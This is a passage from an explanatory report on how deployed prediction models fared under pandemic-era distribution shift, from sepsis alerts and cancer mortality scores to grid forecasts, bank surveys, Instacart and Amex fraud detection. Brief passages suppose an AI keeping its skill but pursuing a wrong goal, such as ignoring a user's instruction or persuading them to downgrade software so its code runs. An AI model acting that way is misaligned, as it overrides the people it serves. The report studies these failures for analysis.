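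Discrimination did not fall at a hospital in Kumamoto, Japan, either. Matsumoto, Nohara and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Generalizability of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Postoperative Delirium*, trained models on 6,497 patients from before April 2020 and tested them on 5,366 from then until February 2022. Their XGBoost model had an AUROC of 0.85 in cross-validation on the earlier patients and 0.88 on the later ones. Its calibration slope on the later patients was 1.22 rather than the ideal 1, which means its predictions were too low for high-risk patients and too high for low-risk ones. This fault is common in models of this type, and without a calibration slope from before the pandemic, we can't tell whether it developed over time or was there from the start.

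*From microbial dynamics to risk prediction* offers a simple explanation for some of these stable results: a pandemic need not cause a large distribution shift for a particular model. The paper's model for predicting infections caught during rehabilitation was trained on pre-pandemic data and kept an AUROC of about 0.71 on patients from 2020 to 2025. Neither the main predictors nor the infection rate had changed significantly between the two periods.

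### Ageing without a sudden change

The broadest of these studies deliberately left out abrupt events. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, paired four standard types of model with 32 datasets and simulated 20,000 deployments of each of the 128 pairs. For each deployment, they picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it, and measured the error after a further random interval, which they call the model's age. They then divided the mean squared error at that age by the error at the time of training. A ratio of 1 means no ageing, while a ratio of 2 means the typical size of an error has grown by about 41%, because the errors are squared before averaging.

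Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91% of the pairs. They do not give the ratio, or the age, at which they counted a pair as degraded, so the figure could include pairs that barely changed. It measures neither how much accuracy models lose nor what share of the models in use are failing. Of the 32 datasets, 15 are about delays at American airports, 11 are about share prices, four are from hospital clinics and two are about the weather. The researchers also kept only pairs that predicted well at first.

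The variety of patterns behind the 91% is more useful than the figure itself. In one case, a neural network stayed accurate for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a linear model trained on the same data hardly aged. Some errors rose and fell over a yearly cycle, so a model could do worse after six months than after twelve. The comparison by Vela and colleagues shows that one model can be much more sensitive than another to the same small shift. They go a little too far in concluding that changes in the data alone do not explain ageing and that its causes lie in the models, because a fixed model's average error would stay the same if the inputs and their right answers kept the same frequencies.

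*Dyport* is a benchmark for programs that suggest new links between biomedical concepts, such as a gene and a disease. Its developers fixed the training data at 2015 and scored the programs on each year from 2016 to 2022. Every program's scores gradually fell.

An earlier benchmark, *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), made this kind of test easy to repeat. It has five datasets with six tasks, and compares each model's score on held-out examples from its training years with its score on later examples. The table shows the results of ordinary training. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for predicting deaths in hospital, where they are the AUROC times 100.

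| Task | Training years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Gender from school portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Field of a research paper from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 |

Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20%, but the drops in this table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting score. Either figure would overstate the effect for a typical dataset, because the researchers included only datasets on which performance fell substantially. They also compared 13 training methods, including several designed for distribution shift, and none was consistently better than ordinary training.

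A model can also score lower on later data because the later cases are harder. Yao and colleagues checked for this by training models on examples from both periods, and they attribute the drop to the shift. The Munich studies did not include such a check, and emergency patients may be harder to rank than planned ones even for a model trained on data from many pandemics.

### Language models after their training cutoff

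A language model's training cutoff is the date at which its developers stopped collecting training text. Any use after that date is in effect a time-split test. In early work cited by Yao and colleagues, Lazaridou and colleagues found that language models were worse at predicting text from after their training period, and that their predictions got worse the later the text was written. But a model can be worse at predicting new phrasing and still answer questions correctly.

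A model's effective cutoff for a subject, the date at which its knowledge ends, can be well before its stated cutoff. People go on writing about an event for years, so the last few months before the stated cutoff are thinly covered. A web page collected in the final month may also have been written long before. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 pages that name a company's former head and 20 that name her successor, who took over two months before the stated cutoff. If few of the pages carry a date, the model may well learn the old answer.

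Unless the prompt or a tool supplies the date, the model also has to infer the year from its training text. That text contains relatively little about the final months before the cutoff, so the model's guess will tend to be too early. One chatbot argued with its user about the date. Putting the date in the prompt should fix questions that need only arithmetic, such as how old someone is. It can also indicate that the model's facts may be out of date, but it doesn't supply the newer facts.

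A search tool can supply the missing facts if it finds them and the model uses them. The tests by Murshed and by Chao and colleagues, described above, show that a model may still answer wrongly when the tool has found the current fact. Murshed's remedy of putting the year beside each retrieved statement can therefore be more useful than putting a date at the top of the prompt.

Outdated answers are unusually easy to spot in computer code, because a program that calls a removed function will stop with an error. In 2023, version 2.0 of pandas, a widely used Python library for working with tables, removed the `append` function for adding rows, and programmers now use `concat` instead. The correct answer to the request "add these rows to my table" therefore changed, which is a concept shift. A model that learned mainly from older code may still write `append`, and a test on a random split of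 that code would count the answer as correct.

### Lost accuracy and wrong goals

A time-split test has an advantage over the game experiments because it uses a change that really happened, not one that researchers designed to defeat the model. But a model that predicts deaths only returns a number for each patient. As with the classifier of wolves and huskies, its errors don't show whether its skill or its goal is at fault. The simplest description is that it learned relationships that fitted its training years better than they fitted the first wave.

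The errors in these tests harmed no one, because the Munich researchers computed their predictions from old records and no doctor acted on them. Hospital staff do respond to alerts from systems in live use.

Code comes closer to Alice's case, because a language model can respond after its first answer fails. A tester could let the old pandas call fail, then show the model the error message and the current documentation. If the model switches to `concat`, its only problem was outdated information. But suppose the model has already used `concat` correctly in another task, and the user has told it to keep the current version of pandas. If it still writes `append`, or tries to persuade the user to install an older version so that its code will run, neither missing information nor missing skill explains its behaviour.

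## Deployed systems measured before and during the pandemic

When the pandemic began, many hospitals and electricity companies already used predictive models every day. Nurses, doctors and grid engineers acted on the models' outputs, so a sudden change in those outputs could disrupt work immediately. Several research groups have since compared records from before and after the spring of 2020.

### Sepsis alerts in 24 American hospitals

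The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff about patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer, Epic Systems, supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals. In *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Piatek quotes Karandeep Singh, who heads a committee on clinical AI at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Singh says the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 that reflects the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan set the alert threshold at 6. Even if the scores were perfectly calibrated, about 94 of every 100 patients with a score of 6 would not develop sepsis in that time, so staff had to expect many false alarms from the start.

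Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, collected patients' sepsis model scores from four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They aligned the records by the week of the first COVID-19 case, applied a threshold of 6 everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The table shows selected weeks.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Patients with an alert |
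|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 1 week before | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 9% and 10%. It more than doubled between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after. The number of alerts rose by 43% although the number of patients fell by 35%. The share generally rose at larger hospitals, while the change varied at smaller ones. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many.

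### Emptier wards and extra alerts

The share of patients with an alert rose from 9.4% to 20.5%, and some of that rise may be due to the loss of low-risk patients. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and patients who come in for those are usually less ill than the ones who remained. If none of the 3,525 patients no longer in hospital would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen to 14.4% without any extra alerts (the original 953 spread over 6,634 patients). Their absence can therefore explain at most 5 of the 11 percentage points. The other 6 come from the 410 additional alerts a day.

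The timing also suggests that factors other than emptier wards were involved. From the week before the first case to the second week after it, the number of patients fell by 33% and alerts rose by 17%. Over the next three weeks, the number of patients fell by only 5%, but alerts rose by 44%.

These figures do not show that the model was wrong. COVID-19 patients were often severely ill, and a good model should raise more alerts when more patients are in danger. Suppose, hypothetically, that sepsis followed 95 of the 953 daily alerts before the pandemic, or 10%. If it followed 136 of the 1,363 later daily alerts, the alerts were equally reliable and there was more sepsis. If it still followed only 95, the share had fallen to 7% and the alerts had become less reliable. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their data fit either explanation.

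*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter published four months earlier, was more definite. It stated that Michigan had to switch the model off because of "spurious alerting", and that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This is a plausible concept shift. COVID-19 also causes fever, so a model that uses fever but not COVID-19 test results could mistake the virus for a bacterial infection. But the letter gives no count of false alerts. Singh co-wrote both publications, and the later one states only that the increase could have resulted from such a shift.

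Wong and colleagues add that even accurate alerts could have been unhelpful, because many hospitals' response to a sepsis alert is designed for bacterial infection and may not suit patients with COVID-19. A model can stay accurate but become less useful if the right response to its output changes.

The model also performed poorly before the pandemic. According to DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, Michigan researchers found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases in 2018 and 2019 and frequently raised false alarms. The number of alerts was steady in the months before the first COVID-19 case, so monitoring that number would not have revealed the problem.

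### Whether other hospitals had a surge

Cabanillas Silva and colleagues cite the American surge but report none in their own study of two German hospitals. They ran a simulation on past records and did not count the alerts that staff received. In earlier work, though, the group had found that its models' average AUROC was almost the same in live use (0.942) as on past records (0.948).

At the German hospital that specialises in heart disease and diabetes, the sepsis model would have raised an alert for 12.8% of patients in 2019, 12.5% in 2020 and 12.8% in 2021. The model missed fewer sepsis cases there during the pandemic than before. At the other hospital, the alert rate rose from 13.1% in 2019 to 14.7% in 2020.

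A short surge can barely show up in yearly figures. If the alert rate at the second hospital had doubled for eight weeks and then returned to normal, the rate for the whole of 2020 would have risen by only about 2 points. The actual increase of 1.5 points could reflect a somewhat smaller surge, or it could continue the rise that began before the pandemic. The flat figures from the heart hospital are better evidence that a surge was not inevitable.

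### An older model and a new disease

Doctors also had to decide whether to rely on existing models for patients with COVID-19. More than 100 American hospitals used the Epic Deterioration Index, which estimates every 15 minutes how likely a patient is to get much worse. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model* (2021) tested it on 392 COVID-19 admissions to one large hospital between March and May 2020. In 103 of these, the patient died in hospital or needed a ventilator or intensive care.

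The index had an AUROC of 0.79, so it ranked the patients fairly well. A score of 68.8 or above identified 14% of them, about 55 people, of whom 74% deteriorated. The median warning time was 24 hours. But this threshold caught only 39% of the patients who deteriorated and missed about 63. The index could therefore help doctors identify a small group at very high risk, but a hospital could not safely assume that everyone below the threshold would be fine.

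The evaluation didn't include earlier patients for comparison, so it doesn't establish whether the index's AUROC of 0.79 was a change from before the pandemic. Later work doesn't supply that baseline, because it studied other patients and its results depend heavily on how predictions are counted. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5 million predictions for 13,737 patients. The index discriminated acceptably when the study counted each prediction separately but poorly when it counted each hospital stay once.

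### A model that flagged too few patients

Missing alerts are much harder to notice than excessive ones. In January 2019, a cancer centre in Pennsylvania began using a model called Conversation Connect to estimate each outpatient's risk of dying within 180 days. If the estimated risk was at least 10%, the system prompted the doctor to consider talking with the patient about their wishes for future care.

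*Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers 237,336 appointments. The share that the model flagged as high-risk fell from 34.7% before March 2020 to 28.2% between June and December 2020. Overall mortality and the patients' ages and other illnesses stayed similar. The false negative rate, the share of deaths that the model failed to flag in advance, rose from 41.0% to 57.5%.

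The probable reason is a change in the model's inputs, which come from the previous six months of a patient's record. During the pandemic, more patients had appointments by phone or video and fewer had blood tests. Appointments with no recent laboratory tests rose from 17.7% to 24.1% of the total. In the later period, the average predicted risk was 1.5% for these appointments and 14.0% for the rest. Before the pandemic, tests may often have been missing because the doctor saw no need for them, but in 2020 they could also be missing because the patient was avoiding the hospital.

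Missing tests probably explain only part of the change. If the model never flagged an appointment without tests, it flagged about 42% of appointments with tests before the pandemic. At that rate, the fall in testing would have reduced the overall share flagged from 34.7% to 32.0%, but the share fell to 28.2%. Some patients who had tests may have had fewer of them, and doctors' notes from video calls may have contained less information, but these are guesses.

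*Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), the published version, also reports in its summary that neither calibration nor overall discrimination declined markedly. The algorithm could still miss cases because a patient whose score slips from 11% to 9% may keep almost the same rank but no longer triggers a prompt.

### Risk scores for five million veterans

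The US Veterans Health Administration uses its Care Assessment Needs algorithm to rank over 5 million patients a year by their risk of being admitted to hospital or dying within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined the version that was trained on 2016 data and entered use in January 2019. The researchers recalculated the scores for each December from 2016 to 2020 and compared them with admissions and deaths in the following 90 days.

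Among veterans in the top tenth by predicted risk, the share who died or were hospitalized fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Kolla and colleagues describe this as a decline in performance and estimate that it added 18,288 false positives. The AUROC stayed stable, but the model became less well calibrated for the highest-risk patients.

Most of that fall has a simple explanation. The score is a rank, so the top tenth always contains about a tenth of the veterans, however many of them fall ill. In the 90 days after December 2016, 3.76% of all the veterans died or went into hospital, and 48.4% of those had been in the top tenth. Four years later, the figures were 2.97% and 48.0%. If the top tenth had still contained exactly 48.4% of the cases, the share of flagged veterans with a bad outcome would have been

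0.484 × 2.97% / 10% = 14.4%

This is almost the same as the 14.3% that Kolla and colleagues found. The model caught nearly the same proportion of cases as before, but there were fewer cases to catch. Some veterans who would otherwise have been admitted may also have counted as false positives because they stayed away from hospitals during the pandemic.

Part of the fall came before the pandemic. The share was still 18.5% for the scores of December 2018, but dropped to 15.7% for those of December 2019. The 90 days after the December 2019 scores ended in March 2020 and overlapped with the pandemic only in the last few weeks, so something other than COVID-19 probably contributed to the drop. Kolla and colleagues compared 2016 with 2018 and 2019 with 2020, so this drop, the largest single one, lies between their two periods.

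The change also affected a figure that managers used to judge the quality of care, the share of high-risk veterans who received a palliative care visit. This share was 2.9% in 2018 and 2.8% in 2020, but it covered a different group of patients. Among those who had a visit, the proportion who neither died nor went into hospital within the 90 days rose from 61.2% to 69.1%.

### Electricity demand in the French lockdown

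A model's errors are easier to measure on an electricity grid than in a hospital because the correct answer is soon known. A company that forecasts its customers' electricity use for the next day can check the forecast against actual use a day later. The French grid operator RTE reported in its *Annexes techniques du Bilan prévisionnel* (2021) that consumption fell by 15% within days of the start of the first lockdown in March 2020.

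EDF, the main French electricity company, relies on a generalized additive model to forecast demand. The model adds up separate effects for variables such as temperature, time of year and day of the week. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) reports that such forecasts are usually off by about 1%. In the first few weeks of the lockdown, the error was about 5%, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

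To test possible fixes, the three EDF researchers trained a model of the same type on data up to August 2019 and ran it on the following months. The table gives the average error as a percentage of actual consumption.

| Method | Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Daily updating | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
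| Daily updating, with a break set at the lockdown | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Further training on new French data | – | 2.78 | 1.80 |
| Adjustment from Italian data only | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| Weighted mixture of 12 forecasts | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

The period before the lockdown also came after the training data, so the usual gap between old and new data doesn't fully explain the rise in error from 1.39% to 4.83%. The original model's error later fell to 3.12% without any repair, as people's behaviour settled down. With the mixture of forecasts, the error was nearly back to normal by the second period.

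The original model's failure resembles obsolete behaviour more closely than the size of the error suggests. Its inputs included consumption on the previous day and in the previous week, so they reflected the fall in demand. This must have helped, since a forecast fixed at the level before the lockdown would have been roughly 18% too high. But the model kept overpredicting because it had learned how much demand normally changes from one day to the next. Demand usually rises sharply from Sunday to Monday, for example, as businesses reopen, but during the lockdown every day looked much like a Saturday. When Obst and colleagues trained the model further, only the weights on past consumption changed significantly.

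Daily updating compares each forecast with the actual result and adjusts the weights on the model's main components. It worked much better when the researchers marked the start of the lockdown as a break, which let the weights change much more at that point than on an ordinary day. They set the date from their own knowledge of the lockdown rather than detecting it in the electricity data.

Italy had locked down a week before France, so the researchers also tried applying the change in Italian demand to the French model. On the first two days, this reduced the typical error from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts. By the second month it was making the forecasts worse, because Italian demand had recovered sooner. Data from elsewhere can help before local data arrive, as long as the adjustment is removed once it no longer fits.

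The errors for the adapted methods come from a reconstruction, not from the forecasts that EDF used. The researchers supplied the models with observed temperatures, which removes weather-forecast errors, and they could design their methods knowing about the lockdown. The 5% error in live use is more direct evidence of the failure, but the researchers don't report how much of it remained after the experts' corrections.

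They warn that poor forecasts are expensive and can threaten the grid, but give no figure for either. In California, the grid operator CAISO (2020) acknowledged that its models could not have predicted the stay-at-home order and said it was still adjusting them. It also reported no effect on grid reliability.

### Cause, harm and goals

Counts from a deployed system can show how large a change was and how quickly it came, but they show how long it lasted only if the counting continues. The sepsis records end in late April 2020, with alerts at their highest level, so it is unclear when the alert rate came down.

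The cause is harder to establish because the pandemic changed many things at once and affected every comparable hospital and grid, so none of these studies had a control group. Researchers could learn more by recording the correct answer for a sample of cases in each period. At Michigan, for example, doctors could have reviewed 200 alerts from February and 200 from April and judged how many of the patients had sepsis.

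Measuring harm requires another kind of record. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts exhausted nurses or delayed anyone's treatment, and pausing the alerts could also have deprived some patients of an early warning. Missing prompts from Conversation Connect may not have changed care, because cancer doctors may have talked to those patients about future care anyway.

These systems, like the hospital models tested on old records, only returned a number or an alert, so their errors cannot show that a system had the wrong goal.

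A company that runs a scheduling assistant could collect more relevant evidence by counting in its own logs how often users reject a suggestion, and how often the assistant then repeats it or argues for it.

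## Surveys and incident reports from deployed systems

Few companies publish counts from their own logs, so most of what outsiders know about models in banks, shops and warehouses in 2020 comes from surveys and from what companies told journalists. These sources cover more kinds of business than the hospital and electricity studies but give much less detail about each model.

### Twenty-six banks in August 2020

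The most informative survey comes from the Bank of England, which supervises British banks. In August 2020, it asked banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning and data science. Seventeen British banks and nine foreign banks with operations in the UK replied, and together they held about 88% of UK bank assets. Six insurers also replied, but the Bank left them out because there were too few to represent their industry.

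Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, report that around 35% of the banks surveyed, or nine of 26, saw a negative effect on the performance of their models. Each bank counts once regardless of how many models it runs, so the figure is a poor measure of the share of models that got worse. Banks could describe an effect as small or large, but the survey did not measure it more precisely. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) adds that more research would be needed to show how much the affected models mattered to the banks' business.

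Bholat and colleagues infer that the cause was probably the sudden movement in economic conditions, such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, in which a lender lets borrowers postpone payments. Forbearance could mislead a model because a borrower who stopped paying in 2019 was probably in trouble, while one who stopped in 2020 might only have accepted the bank's offer of a break. That change in what missed payments indicate would be a concept shift. Bholat and colleagues also mention that traditional models needed recalibrating, so the problem was not limited to machine learning.

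According to the survey, the crisis caused both "data drift" and "concept drift", but the survey doesn't establish how much of each there was. Its definition of concept drift, a change in the statistical properties of the data, is broad enough to include covariate shift.

August 2020 may have been too early to see some failures, because a credit model predicts whether people will repay, and it can take months or years to find out. The government had also guaranteed 100% of the value of its Bounce Back Loans to businesses. Lenders made these loans without assessing the borrower's creditworthiness, so mistakes by credit models could not show up there. On the other hand, some banks may have reported worse performance because their models' inputs looked strange, before they knew whether the predictions were wrong.

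The banks were also answering their own supervisor, which gave them a reason to play down problems. Still, the survey suggests that the trouble did not discourage them from using the technology. Half expected the pandemic to make machine learning and data science more important to their operations, and none expected it to make them less important. Some used machine learning to process the surge in applications for guaranteed loans.

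A lender can also change its decisions without changing its model. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Data Science, Quarantined* reports that JPMorgan Chase raised its minimum credit score for new and refinanced mortgages to 700 and its minimum down payment to 20%. An executive at another company said it kept modelling customers as before but added an extra risk factor. Someone who saw only that these lenders were rejecting more applicants could mistake a deliberate policy for a malfunctioning model.

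### Larger percentages from weaker surveys

The financial data company Refinitiv got more dramatic results when it surveyed firms that use machine learning. Basar (2020), in *COVID-19 Increases Investment In AI/ML*, gives the main result as "72% of firms' models were negatively impacted" in the second quarter of 2020. She adds that 12% of firms declared their models obsolete and 15% were building new ones. FinTech Intel's *New Refinitiv research reveals machine learning is maturing in finance*, written in Refinitiv's own voice, reports the 72% in nearly the same words.

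The phrase could mean that 72% of all the models got worse, or that 72% of the firms had at least one model that did. If every firm runs 20 models, and 72% of firms have exactly one that got worse, only 3.6% of the models are affected. Business Recorder's *COVID-19 pandemic deals body blow to quant models, study shows* (2020) changed the claim again, reporting that the pandemic had hurt 72% of investors who rely on such models. Whether an investor lost money doesn't establish whether their model got worse.

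*76% of UK data leaders* is a press release from Big Data LDN, which runs a conference for people who work with data. According to its headline, 76% of British data leaders said COVID had made their AI models redundant. That is more than twice the Bank's 35%, even though "redundant" is a much stronger term than the Bank's "negative impact", and more than six times Refinitiv's 12% for firms with obsolete models. The surveys asked different people in different industries, so the results could all be accurate, but a headline from a conference organiser is weak evidence for a failure rate. The Bank's figure is the safest of the three because it is clear who answered and what the percentage counts.

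### Instacart's missing groceries

Instacart delivers groceries from other companies' stores. A customer orders through its app, and a worker called a shopper collects the items. Nobody sets the items aside in advance, so a model estimates the chance that each one will be on the shelf. If the chance is low, the app suggests choosing a replacement in case the item is out of stock.

Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reports that Instacart's model grew less accurate from mid-March 2020, with a measure of its performance falling from 93% to 61%. Customers had started stockpiling toilet paper, hand sanitizer, eggs and cheese, but the model had learned from weeks of normal buying. Instacart's engineers cut the training data from several weeks to at most ten days, had the model update its estimates every hour instead of every three hours,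 and adjusted its settings. By early June, the measure had risen to about 85%.

The shorter training period helps because data from before the change drops out sooner. Five days after a sudden change, a model trained on the last ten days gets half its examples from the new conditions, compared with only 18% for one trained on the last four weeks. But the shorter period also provides less data, which matters most for items that people rarely buy. Sharath Rao, Instacart's machine-learning director, described this to Vanian as a trade-off between the volume and the freshness of the data.

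The meaning of the 61% is less clear. Vanian says the figure measures how many items shoppers found, but also writes of how often the model was "correct", which can be different. Suppose customers order 100 items and each has a 93% chance of being in stock, so shoppers find about 93. After a week of panic buying, each item has a 61% chance, and the model estimates this perfectly. If the app still offers the items and customers still order them, shoppers will find about 61. The measure will have fallen by 32 points even though the model's estimates were right.

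There was probably some real error too. Instacart later wrote that its model struggled to keep pace with the changes and that the gap between predicted and actual availability grew, but it didn't say how large the gap was.

The same account also describes failing supply chains and stores short of staff. Instacart took on hundreds of thousands of new shoppers to handle a rise in orders, which the company put at 500% over the previous year in *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*. A shopper on a first visit to a store may report that the eggs have run out when a more experienced colleague would have found them. That report lowers measured performance and also becomes training data, because the model learns from what shoppers mark as found or not found.

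The recovery to 85% also has several possible explanations. The engineers' changes may have worked, but people eventually stop stockpiling and stores restock. Instacart can also raise the share of items found without improving the model, by offering fewer doubtful items. To separate these explanations, the company would have had to keep the old model running in the background and compare its predictions with the new model's on the same orders.

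### A fraud model that American Express held back

In February 2020, American Express was about to launch Gen X, a new model for detecting card fraud. Tech Brew's *Amex’s Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live. Then Covid Hit* reconstructs what happened from interviews with the team. The model estimates the probability of fraud using more than 1,000 decision trees, each a short series of questions about a purchase. If the probability exceeds a certain threshold, the company declines the card and texts the customer to check whether the purchase is genuine.

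Two typical questions in fraud detection are whether the customer has visited the store in the last six months and whether the amount is unusually high for them. Before the pandemic, an unfamiliar store and a large bill were reasonable grounds for suspicion. In March 2020, both were often the result of ordinary shopping. Honest customers were going from one supermarket to another and buying in bulk, and people who had always shopped in person were ordering pyjamas and prescriptions online.

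The team had been testing Gen X on various scenarios and found that many of its assumptions no longer made sense, so they decided to overhaul it. Meanwhile, other staff adjusted the existing system to let through certain kinds of purchase that it would probably have treated as suspicious. Gen X went live for 10% of cardholders in November 2020 and reached all 112 million cards in January 2021. The process should have taken about three months but took nearly a year.

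The changed spending explains only part of the delay. The team also had trouble renting enough computing power from Amazon Web Services once lockdowns began. Testing one idea took up to a month, and staff worked at weekends, when demand seemed to be lower. Amazon declined to give Tech Brew its usage figures, so the report of a shortage relies on the team's account.

Tech Brew reports that the new spending patterns triggered fraud alerts, but not how many customers' cards the company wrongly declined. Gen X itself declined none, because it wasn't in use. The case is better evidence that a company can catch an outdated model before launch than that such a model caused harm.

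Its older models had made similar mistakes before the pandemic. In October 2019, the team tried to work out why the company was declining cards at a popular American music festival. They found the cause after about an hour's discussion, but Tech Brew doesn't report what it was.

### Amazon, face masks and a video filter

Amazon's customers changed their habits quickly. According to Heaven's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*, the site's top ten search terms for 12–18 April 2020 were all for masks or for cleaning and hygiene products. Phone cases, phone chargers and Lego had dropped out of the top ten products within a few days.

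This shows that the inputs to Amazon's models must have changed, but not how the models responded. A Gizmodo article connects the change to shortages of toilet paper and bottled water and to deliveries that arrived days late. It explains that Amazon uses algorithms to predict sales and decide when to restock, but the experts it quotes are from other companies, and no one from Amazon confirms that a forecast failed. Even a perfect forecast would not have made more toilet paper available. Amazon was also deliberately putting high-priority items first, which would delay other orders whatever its models predicted.

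Claims about Amazon's recommendations are also hard to interpret. Some observers thought in 2020 that the site had begun to favour sellers who shipped their own goods. If it had, the cause could have been a model handling new data badly or a sensible attempt to reduce the load on Amazon's overstretched warehouses.

Gizmodo reports a clearer case from Teradata, a company that sells analytics software. One of its products detects people in video from shop cameras and relies heavily on finding their faces. When shoppers put on masks, the product began to miss some of them. This is a covariate shift, because masks changed how shoppers looked but not whether they should be detected as people. Teradata's vice-president described the problem himself, even though it reflected badly on the product, but he gave no figures.

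Gizmodo also describes a failure from March 2019, when a terrorist who murdered 51 people in New Zealand livestreamed the attack on Facebook. Facebook's automatic filter for violent content did not detect the video. Gizmodo attributes this to the first-person viewpoint, because the filter had not been trained on similar videos. People had to remove the video by hand while users kept posting copies. In this case a single event fell outside what the filter had been trained on, whereas the grocery and fraud cases involved a general change in habits.

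### Three questions about each case

Shah and colleagues made up the story of Alice's assistant, so we know that its training never included a pandemic, that it kept its skill, and that no business decision caused its behaviour. The table covers the same three points for the real cases.

| Case | Was the condition absent from training? | Did the system stay competent? | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
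| Instacart's availability model, 2020 | Yes at first, since it learned from the preceding weeks | Its predictions got worse by an unknown amount | Empty shelves, inexperienced shoppers and a surge in orders |
| American Express's Gen X model, 2020 | Yes, for spending under lockdown | Unknown in live use, since the company held it back | A shortage of computing power caused part of the delay |
| Amazon's forecasts and recommendations, 2020 | Probably | Unknown | Shortages, strained warehouses and a decision to put some goods first |
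| Teradata's shop cameras, 2020 | Probably, for masks on most shoppers | No, it missed people | None is obvious, but Teradata gave no figures |
| Facebook's video filter, 2019 | Yes, according to Gizmodo | No, it missed the video | The filter may have had other weaknesses |

The first question is the easiest because the dates usually settle it. The second is much harder. Answering it for Instacart and Amazon would require comparing their models' predictions with the actual outcomes, and neither company published both. The rival explanations are strongest where the system was one part of a large operation that was also under strain in other ways. The sepsis alerts in American hospitals raised the same problem because the patients had changed as well.

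None of these cases shows a system keeping its skill and using it for the wrong goal. The fraud model is the closest to a case where one could look for this, because it acts on its prediction and the customer can reply. If a cardholder confirms by text that a large grocery bill is genuine and the system then declines the next such purchase, it is doing roughly what Alice's assistant does after she asks for a video call. But the simplest explanation would be that the reply had not yet reached the model. American Express's team did decide that it needed to analyse cardholders' replies faster.

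At Instacart, the model's measured performance improved after it received fresh data, as one would expect if the fault was outdated information. The improvement does not rule out every other fault, but the company's account gives no sign that the model was hard to correct.

### Whether one change can make many systems fail together

A pandemic reaches every bank and shop at about the same time, so failures that would normally be scattered may happen together. Shah and colleagues worry about a cascade in which a change in one previously fixed feature makes only a few systems fail at first, and those failures lead to others. They take the idea from a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

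The claim that a single event can damage many models directly is different from the claim that one model's failure can cause another's. The nine banks in the Bank of England's survey are evidence for the first claim. They reported worse performance in the same year and blamed the same event, although the effects could have been small and 17 banks did not report any. Refinitiv's 72% is also evidence for the first claim, but it is unclear what the figure counts, so it is a poor guide to how widespread the damage was. Gizmodo also writes that the pandemic caused many kinds of failure at the same time, but does not count them.

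Companies that use different models can still fail together if they trained them on data from the same period. If ten banks build separate models from records of the same decade, all ten may lack examples of a pandemic. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of failing in any given year. If the failures were independent, the chance that all ten would fail in the same year would be 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If instead all ten fail in every pandemic year and no other, and 1% of years are pandemic years, the chance is 1%. Each model is equally reliable in both cases, but a regulator who assumed independence would greatly underestimate the chance of all ten failing together.

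Sharing a model makes this worse, because the banks then also share any mistake its developer made. Bholat and colleagues found that small banks increased their use of outside data, infrastructure and models during the pandemic, and they warn that several banks relying on the same model could create a risk to the whole financial system. Their article doesn't report how many banks used the same model or whether any shared model failed at several banks at once.

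The surveys provide no evidence for the second claim, that one failure leads to another. The Bank asked its questions once, in August 2020, so its results cannot show which failures came first. To identify a cascade, researchers would need to know when each failure happened and how it led to the next. For example, a grocery app's wrong predictions might send its customers to a rival, whose own model then fails because of the unexpected orders. Researchers would also have to show that the rival's orders hadn't risen because of the pandemic itself.

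In the American Express case, lockdown increased demand for cloud computing, and the resulting shortage slowed the team repairing the fraud model. This is a link between systems, but it isn't the cascade Shah and colleagues have in mind, because the cloud service was not an AI system making wrong predictions. It does suggest that a shared shock can damage models and make them harder to fix at the same time.

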